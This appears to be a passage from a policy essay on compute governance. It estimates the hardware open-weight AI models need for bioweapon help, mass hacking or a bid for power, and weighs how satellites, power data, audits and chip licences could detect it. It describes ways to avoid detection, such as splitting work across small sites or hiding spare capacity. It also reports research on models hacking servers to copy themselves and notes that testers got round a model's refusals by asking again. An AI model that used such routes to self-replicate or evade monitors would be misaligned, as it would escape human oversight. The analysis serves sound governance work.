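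### One copy, a thousand or a million

| Danger | Copies running at once | Rough hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help to one attacker | 1 | One gaming card to four strong desktop computers |
| Cyberattack or fraud on a large scale | Hundreds to thousands | Tens to thousands of data-centre chips |
| Automated AI research, or a bid for power | Perhaps a million or more | Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips |

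The pessimistic argument is strongest for expert help. One person needs only one copy of the AI to answer their questions, so R equals h and falls just as fast. A monitor watching hardware would have to notice a single computer to catch this.

The computing needed for large-scale fraud and hacking is harder to estimate. A fraudster who wants to talk to thousands of people at once needs nearly as many copies of the AI, or fewer if the victims reply slowly. On shared servers, a few hundred copies would fit in one room.

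The argument is weakest for someone who wants to automate AI research or seize power with AI. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run "millions" of copies of it. At thirty copies per eight-chip server, a million copies of GLM-5.2 would need about 270,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each roughly twice as fast as an H100. The result is similar using the central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, at which a million minds would need a million H100s. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

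Comparing R with the detection floor F shows only whether a project could stay hidden at a single site. A project can also run independent copies at many sites, each smaller than F, in which case it needs at least R ÷ F sites. With 270,000 chips and a floor of 1,000, that is 270 hidden sites, and the project has to buy, power and staff every one of them without anyone disclosing them.

A project might also start small and steal the rest of its hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether a model could break into a server and install a working copy of itself there. The researchers built the target web applications with one easy flaw each. A copy can only move to a server with suitable graphics chips, and few servers reachable from the internet have them, so finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck. That limit will weaken as models shrink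 and more servers get these chips. For an AI that can spread like this, R is the amount of hardware it must eventually control, and it may need very little at the start.

A bid for power may continue to require a lot of hardware, because the attacker has to overcome companies and governments that also have AI. If better algorithms let the attacker run ten times as many copies on the same chips, the defenders can usually do the same. The attacker then needs a certain share of the world's computing power, and that share doesn't shrink when h falls.

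### Why the law counts training computation

The legal thresholds in force are based on training compute, not on h or n. The EU AI Act applies extra requirements to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, together with the company's revenue, to decide which developers must meet its transparency rules.

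Training computation is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips and the hours they will run. For years it also predicted a model's capabilities fairly well. Ord adds that a high threshold lets regulators concentrate on a few systems and leave the great majority of developers alone.

Training compute is a poor guide to the hardware a finished model needs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token of training text. A developer can therefore reach 10^25 FLOP with a 400-billion-parameter model and 4.2 trillion tokens, or with a 40-billion-parameter model and 42 trillion tokens. The law treats these two models alike, but if all their parameters are active and each takes 4 bits, the larger model takes up 200 GB and the smaller one 20 GB, which is small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

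Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because users can make up for a smaller training run by using more computation on each task. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under both thresholds, performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much computation on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord thinks that OpenAI's deep research tool, which was based on o3, may have outperformed a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, although it was technically below that threshold.

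He doesn't conclude that regulators should drop the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of computation. To fix the thresholds' shortcomings, he considers adding a second, lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, or directly testing what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's AI Office can already classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but SB 53 as passed does not allow this.

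Neither repair would cover someone who downloads the weights, because that person has trained nothing and no training threshold applies. A regulator may also struggle to find out whether an open-weight model exceeds a threshold. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot's announcement of that model did not disclose how much computation went into it.

### When the weights are not enough

Ord's analysis of inference scaling is the main reason to think R could rise for some dangers. According to the figures he cites, using ten times as much computation on a task improves the result about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. If new abilities come mainly from using more computation per task, having the weights is not enough for a large operation, because a longer t in the formula for n means more copies. Ord also thinks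 the first systems to match human workers might cost more to run than the workers' wages.

Ord expects extra computation to help most on long tasks that reward methodical reasoning, and on tasks where the model can check its own answer, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking has both features, and a model can check whether its attack succeeded. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that measured the hacking tasks models can complete by how long they take people. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, raising the token limit from 2 million to 10 million increased that time from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

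A single attack is still cheap even with a very large token budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, runs simulated attacks on company networks with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one such attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone with one target could pay for a hundred attempts.

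On a home computer, the main constraint is time. Prices this low suggest that most of the 100 million tokens are text the agent has already read, which providers keep in memory and charge little for. If the agent wrote 2 million of them, a machine that writes 30 tokens per second would need about 19 hours, plus the time for reading. So inference scaling makes it much harder to attack a thousand companies in a week, but hardly affects someone who wants to attack one.

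Even the protection against large operations lasts only until a developer trains a model to reach the same performance with less computing. Ord describes how this could work in repeated rounds. A model thinks for a long time about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking. The new model then thinks for a long time about harder problems. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, starting from random play. After 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, while the best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network reached 3,055, which is professional level.

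The version that used little computation therefore gained enough skill to match a professional, but heavy computation still added more than 2,000 points. If language models behave the same way, small machines will keep gaining abilities that used to need heavy computation, and people with data centres will stay ahead of them. Ord is unsure that language models will behave this way. The rounds may stop helping quickly, or they may work only in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek showed that one round can work by distilling R1 into a smaller model.

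In October 2025, Ord considered a scenario in which pretraining stays near the level of GPT-5. OpenAI's loss data suggest that pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026. This puts more of the new capability into the weights, so the need for heavy inference now looks like a weaker barrier than it did when he wrote.

### Help in a biology laboratory

Advice on biological weapons is the usual example of a danger that needs only one copy of a model. The best evidence on whether such advice works comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other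 half also had the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

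So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates they found, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is decent evidence that those models don't give novices a very large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

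Computing power had little to do with the outcome. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in the eight weeks. A computer that writes 10 tokens per second could produce that many in 39 hours, a quarter of the time participants had in the laboratory. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. More chips would not have given participants the practical skill they lacked, or corrected the wrong DNA sequences and reagents that the models often gave them.

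Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the newest models. The age of the trial's models matters less for small hardware, because in 2025 the models that fit on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on general benchmarks. If that lag held, a gaming card could run something comparable to the trial's models by about the middle of 2026. The comparison is rough, because small models store fewer obscure facts and 60% of the AI group relied on the models to interpret photographs. But it suggests that a novice with a gaming card in 2026 would have had about as much trouble as the people in the trial.

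This result is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. A single copy of the right model might remove the last obstacle for them.

### Hacking tests on open-weight models

Hacking requires no laboratory skill, so a model's capability translates more directly into danger than it does in biology. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but the testers got past this by asking again. AISI cautions that these results apply only to hacking, so they do not show how far open models lag in biology.

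AISI tests longer attacks on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its success rate against a well-run company would be lower, because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained an intentional way in.

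K3 was much weaker at turning a known flaw into a working attack. The same assessment used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The goal was to make the target run any program the attacker chooses, the most serious kind of break-in. K3 never succeeded, while the leading models succeeded on an average of 20 flaws.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out three months later. During training, Moonshot had noticed that the model was becoming good at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The skill came partly from security material in the general data and partly from security exercises in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and measured the difference. As Maier explains, Moonshot's test gives the model a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint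 about a recently disclosed flaw, for example in the Linux kernel. The model has three attempts to take control of the program with its normal protections switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking data left in | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves four tasks in five. Selective training seems to offer limited protection, because much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary software skill.

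K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so it needs about the same hardware. Someone who had bought four desktop computers to run K3 in the summer could download the new weights in November and solve more than twice as many of these tasks. AISI later tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed model from June.

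DeepSeek V4.1-Flash matters even more for R, because it scored higher and is much smaller. DeepSeek (2026) gives its size as 552 billion parameters, which take up about 276 GB at 4 bits. It would fit on one desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, which costs roughly $10,000. The model activates 16 billion parameters to write a token, so the bandwidth formula allows up to about 100 tokens per second on an M3 Ultra. It activates only 8 billion to read one, which speeds up prompt reading, a slow step on small machines. By this measure, one strong desktop computer was enough for expert-level work on known software flaws by September 2026.

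Even smaller models can do some of this work with a well-designed harness, a program that breaks the job into steps and manages the model's tools. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) found that such a harness let small models carry out more complicated attacks in hacking exercises. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites earlier work in which a 32-billion-parameter model with a simple harness succeeded at replication 70% of the time. A model of that size fits on a gaming card. Because a harness is software, improving it can reduce R without a new model or chip.

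The hardest targets are still out of reach for open-weight models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled for the test, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. Based on the lag measured in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an open-weight model might succeed by the middle of 2027. Nobody knows how much hardware that model will need.

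### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

These tests measure what one copy can do. To estimate R for a large operation, an analyst also has to guess the number of copies, n, and the two uncertainties multiply. If the analyst thinks a large cyberattack would take 1 to 10 H100s per copy and 100 to 10,000 copies, the estimate of R ranges from 100 to 100,000 H100s.

| | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
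| 1 H100 per copy | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| 10 H100s per copy | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

Together, the tenfold and hundredfold uncertainties give a thousandfold range, from 100 to 100,000 chips. At $30,000 per chip, the hardware for the attack could cost between $3 million and $3 billion. The chips would draw between 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply, and 70 megawatts, which takes a large data centre.

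The values in the corners of the table overstate the range a little, because both guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach them. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. The range for R is then √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 factors of ten, or about 170-fold, from roughly 240 to 42,000 H100s. It may be narrower still, since small models need less hardware per copy but fail more often and so need more copies.

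This also makes the timing very uncertain. If the hardware needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year, a thousandfold range in the hardware estimate becomes a 6.3-year range in the date. If it falls to a tenth each year, the range is 3 years. Two analysts who agree about every trend in chips and algorithms could still differ by that much about when a criminal group with a fixed budget could carry out the attack.

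### Measurements that would narrow the range

The hardware needed per copy is easier to measure. Testers can give the same harmful task to models of different sizes and find the smallest that succeeds. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) has roughly the right design. It tests twelve combinations of model and quantization level that fit on one consumer graphics card, using 360 runs across ten tasks that each require reproducing a known software flaw. The paper appeared only in November 2026, and the researchers knew of no earlier systematic study of this kind. Government testers could also report how much memory each model uses and how long an attack takes on a consumer computer.

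For biology, the obvious step is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, including open-weight ones that run on a single machine. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the new trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Separate trials with trained biologists would show whether they gain more from AI than novices do.

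Measuring n would help most. In the example, it accounts for four fifths of the variance in R on a logarithmic scale, and cutting its range from a hundredfold to tenfold would shrink the range for R from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. Testers could run 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies against networks with active defenders and record how the damage grows. If ten copies do nearly as much damage as a thousand, because the easy targets run out or the defenders react, then large-scale attacks need far less hardware than one would expect from the number of victims. If damage keeps growing in proportion to the number of copies, somebody with a few computers can do only limited harm. No such experiment is possible for a bid for power, and the estimate of a million copies is based on little more than how many the largest companies can run.

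## What can be detected from outside, by size of site

A monitor has to find a computer before it can check what the computer is doing. The detection floor F is the smallest size at which a monitoring system finds nearly all sites without raising more false alarms than investigators can follow up. Suppose a satellite programme recognises 95% of data centres of a certain size but also mistakes 1% of other buildings of that size for data centres. In a country with a million such buildings, investigators would have to pick out a real hidden site from among 10,000 false alarms.

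The detection floor, F, therefore depends on how sharp the pictures are and how many ordinary buildings resemble the target. F is thousands of chips for satellites, but could in principle be one chip for a complete register of chip sales.

### A gigawatt campus

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts and has the same capacity as 1.475 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find and measure AI data centres, mostly from public sources. Free satellite images show when a company clears the land. Sharper commercial images show cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. The diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the permit documents often give their number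 and capacity.

Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site uses. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. Where they could compare their estimates only with an indirect figure, the estimates were 77% to 118% of it, but they had tuned the method on the same data. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they misidentified the type of cooling and at first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the size of the building.

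Infrared images show whether a site is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a 700-megawatt site in Texas, sharp enough to distinguish features 3.5 metres across. That site mines cryptocurrency, but AI chips would give off the same kind of heat, so the heat alone would not show which of the two a site is used for.

Foreign governments can use these methods without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But even at the largest sites, outsiders often cannot tell which company is using the chips.

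### From 10,000 chips down to 100

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how the outward signs of a data centre change as it gets smaller. They considered only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else has a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
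| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Thousands of data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and few buildings that small have cooling towers, so one that does stands out. With 1,000 chips, the equipment on the roof looks like a supermarket's. With 100, the installation fits in a 12-metre container.

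Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. Their evidence is a single image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its test set and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better with secret equipment. These results don't account for owners who try to hide their sites, and in that case Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Some buildings are hard to recognise even when nobody is trying to hide them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

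Electricity records offer an independent check. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a data centre's consumption hardly changes, so a utility can list its customers with flat, heavy loads. The list narrows the search for a 10-megawatt site but is almost useless for a 100-kilowatt one. This method also requires the utility's help, which a foreign monitor may not get.

A meter that takes many readings per second can reveal more, because many chips work in step during training and their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that takes 20 readings a second. In that model, detection depends on how large the AI workload is compared with the interference and noise. According to *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026), a grid operator can tell from electrical measurements alone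 whether the loads of several data centres are moving together, and becomes more certain the longer it watches. Inference for thousands of unrelated users lacks this shared rhythm, so these methods would probably be worse at recognising it.

Internet traffic reveals little about inference because text takes up little space. The eight-chip server that Lambda tested generated 1,264 tokens per second, or about 5 kilobytes of text. A site with 10,000 such chips would generate about 6 megabytes (50 megabits) per second, less than many home connections can carry. The software that delivers the text may multiply this several times, but the total would still be normal for a business. Training clusters exchange far more data, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. Inference split between distant sites is the exception, because those sites must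 exchange data over an external network.

People who rent chips are easier to find than people who own them, even if they use only a few. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and bandwidth they take. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as ready for monitoring now. It also cites software that recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Identity checks would let a monitor learn who is behind an account. However, each cloud company can see only its own customers, and none can see the chips that other firms keep on their own premises.

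In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that a developer might spread a large training run across many sites, each smaller than the proposed reporting thresholds.

### A room with 16 H100s

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. The chips draw about 11 kilowatts, and other equipment and cooling bring the total to roughly 16 to 22 kilowatts, as much as two or three home electric car chargers. The chips' combined memory of 1,280 GB is enough for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter. Based on Lambda's test, and counting a B200 as two H100s, the servers could probably handle about thirty users at once.

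This room would not stand out in satellite images or electricity records. Sensors can detect the vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions of computing equipment, but someone has to place them close by, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole city. An inspector who walked in would recognise the servers immediately, but would first need the address.

Purchase records are the best way to find a site with only 16 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $480,000, and only a limited number of companies sell such servers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would start monitoring at about this size, relies mainly on several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. These records are less useful once chips change hands illegally. Epoch AI's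 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s to China in 2024, enough for over 6,000 sites of this size.

Routine inspections could cover many small sites if their owners registered them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 100 kilowatts. If one team can inspect a site every working day, 40 to 120 teams could visit them all once a year. That is a modest number for an international agreement, but the inspections would not cover unregistered sites.

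### A single workstation

A desktop computer that runs an open-weight model offline creates no network traffic or cloud records, and its heat and power use are ordinary. The shop may have recorded the sale, but millions of people buy similar machines for other reasons. An inspector who entered the right house would have to search the computer's files to learn anything. Unless governments put controls on consumer devices themselves, investigators would normally need a tip from someone who knows the owner, or evidence from a crime that leads to the computer.

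The hardware R needed to give a single attacker expert help is therefore already below F for every method of outside detection. This conclusion does not extend to a project that needs thousands of chips, even if it spreads them over many small sites.

### Why people and money are harder to hide

Splitting a project among small sites makes each building less conspicuous, but the project still needs just as many chips and usually more staff. For example, running a million copies of GLM-5.2 would take 270 sites with 1,000 chips each. Satellites might miss every site, but the chips would cost at least $8 billion, even at H100 prices.

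Each person who knows about the project might report it. If each of m people does so with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 1%, a group of five has a 5% chance of exposure and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. With five people at each of the 270 sites, or 1,350 in all, exposure is almost certain. These figures assume that people act independently. They are too high if people who share a cause, or fear the same government, all stay silent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

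Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Small projects leave less human and financial evidence, since they have fewer people who might talk. But the amount of such evidence depends on the size of the whole project, while what an image or a power reading can detect depends on the size of each building.

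### How much of the world's AI computing is in view

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later ownership figures imply about 20 million at the end of 2025. The share at sites it has located has grown quickly. In late 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the total. By December 3, 2026, the database covered 99 sites with an estimated 46% (90% confidence range 30% to 79%).

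Most of the remainder is probably not hidden. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, and its coverage outside the United States is still expanding.

Researchers can trace considerably more of the stock to an owner than to an address. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted as H100-equivalents) have a named owner. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown buyers. They think researchers could trace many of these too with further work, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

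A million chips would be enough for large-scale automated AI research if one group had them all. The unexplained chips are probably scattered among many ordinary buyers, but the public data cannot rule out that one group has them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* stresses that the owners of AI chips are often not their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. A regulator with access to the records of a few cloud companies could therefore track much of the computing behind the strongest models.

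These figures cover data-centre chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out gaming cards and desktop computers, so even a complete map of those chips would miss machines that can run open-weight models.

### Checking what a declared site runs

At a declared site, the monitor has to check that the work the owner reports is genuine and that no chips are doing anything else.

For declared inference, the operator can keep a record of each request, the answer, the version of the model and its settings. The monitor picks some records at random and recomputes the answers on a trusted machine. If a fraction f of the records is false and the monitor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

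1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. These numbers do not grow with the size of the site, so sampling takes little work even for a company that answers a billion requests a day. Checking an answer is also faster than writing it, because the computer can process the answer in parallel, as it does a prompt.

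Recomputing requires a record of the random numbers used, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Chips may also add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which occasionally changes a word. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation. Protecting confidentiality is harder, because the requests contain private text and the weights are a trade secret. The recomputing would have to take place in a small data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" for rival states.

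Sampling cannot find work that the operator left out of the records. To look for such work, the monitor multiplies the number of chips by the hours they could have run and subtracts the work it has verified. Power meters or devices that intercept traffic between chips can help show how busy the chips were. If a monitor can account for 95% of the capacity of a site with 10,000 B200s, the remaining capacity, equal to 500 chips, could run about 1,900 copies of GLM-5.2. That is far too few to automate AI research on a large scale, but it may be enough for a major fraud or hacking campaign.

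Some methods that work for training do not help with inference. Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. This would not prevent harmful inference. For inference, they suggest securing the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. This could protect a company's secret model, but not an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

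### Chips that report their location or need a licence

Some proposals build the monitoring into the chip. To verify a chip's location, a server at a known address sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds means that

distance ≤ (speed of light × t) ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have been busy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

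A time-limited licence goes further by giving the chip an allowance that runs down as it works. To continue, the chip needs a new signed licence from the authority. Without one, it stops or slows down, in one design to 1% of its normal speed. Another design spreads 10,000 small locks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion.

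With licences, the authority would not have to find the chip, because the owner would have to come forward to keep using it. F could then fall to a single chip, and the room with 16 chips would no longer be a problem. But this would work only for chips built to require a licence, and the H100s already sold were not. Licensing would also give whoever issues the licences power over other countries' computers, which many governments would reject.

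### How ready these methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of such mechanisms in April 2026:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Ready now | Cover only rented chips |
| Inspections on site | Ready now | Need many staff and are not continuous |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | Companies do not pool their information |
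| Location checks by software | Near term | Depend on the chip's secret key |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Needs research | Owners can tamper with chips they hold |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

The methods that are ready mostly suit a government supervising companies on its own territory, while those that rival states would most need are the least developed. The paper estimates that counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. According to the paper, defeating the chips' protection should cost companies and criminals more than complying, and inspectors should be able to tell if a state has broken it, but the chips need not be tamper-proof.

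Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement about rules covering work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. Operators will probably be able to circumvent chip features and external monitoring devices until researchers solve several open problems, including how to check intercepted traffic against operators' declared work.

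Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about the timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report. They judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and the need to cover small data centres as well as large ones. One of their schemes requires special verification hardware in every data centre, and a data centre that all parties trust to run the checks.

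Devices added to existing machines could arrive sooner than new chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor that checks what the neighbouring AI chip is doing in less than two years. Inspectors could then fit it to chips already in use, if they knew where those chips were.

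## What it would take to monitor or restrict consumer devices

Nobody has a list of the world's gaming cards and laptops, and no agency could inspect them all. A government trying to control them would have to work through manufacturers, shops, software or the people who distribute models. The closer consumer hardware comes to the data-centre chips that governments already regulate, the more devices it would need to cover.

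### Gaming cards, laptops and the H100

| Machine | 16-bit FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10^15 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | about $30,000 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | about 2 × 10^14 | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB/s | under $2,500 in 2025 |
| M3 Ultra desktop | 2.6 × 10^13 | up to 512 GB | 819 GB/s | roughly $10,000 with full memory |
| Ordinary laptop | a few times 10^12 | 16 GB | about 100 GB/s | around $1,000 |

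The gaming card has about a fifth of the H100's arithmetic speed but more than half its bandwidth, and bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed when one person runs one model. The bandwidth formula gives a maximum of 120 tokens per second on the card and 220 on the H100 for the 15 GB version of Qwen3.6 27B. The laptop would have almost no memory left after loading the file and could write at most 7 tokens per second.

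A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty that would start monitoring at 16 H100s, has made a similar comparison. The researcher thinks the gap between an H100 and the top consumer cards is less than a thousandfold and probably less than tenfold. For most laptops, the researcher guesses the gap is 3 to 300 times, and there are no good published measurements to narrow that range. The researcher thinks the world could tolerate a ban on the best gaming cards, but that a ban on laptops would be very costly or impossible.

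*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have a technical body decide which products count as AI chips. That decision matters a lot because the agreement sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, and sixteen H100s have the arithmetic speed of about 80 RTX 5090s. Someone could stay within the limit and run a separate copy of a 27-billion-parameter model on each of those 80 cards.

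Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the line between AI chips and consumer devices is easy to draw, because an H100 costs $40,000 by his figure and no cheaper device contains such a chip. He adds that combining hundreds of small chips to equal one H100 is uneconomic, which is fair for phones and laptops. But five top gaming cards can do as much arithmetic per second as an H100 for less than half the price, although they exchange data much more slowly.

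Price also makes gaming cards attractive to countries that cannot buy data-centre chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, simulates how many cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and have three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. However, the report projects that in practice data-centre chips will train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. A well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions. Better policy and enforcement might cut the number to about a third. The larger stockpiles would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but too small to keep up with frontier models.

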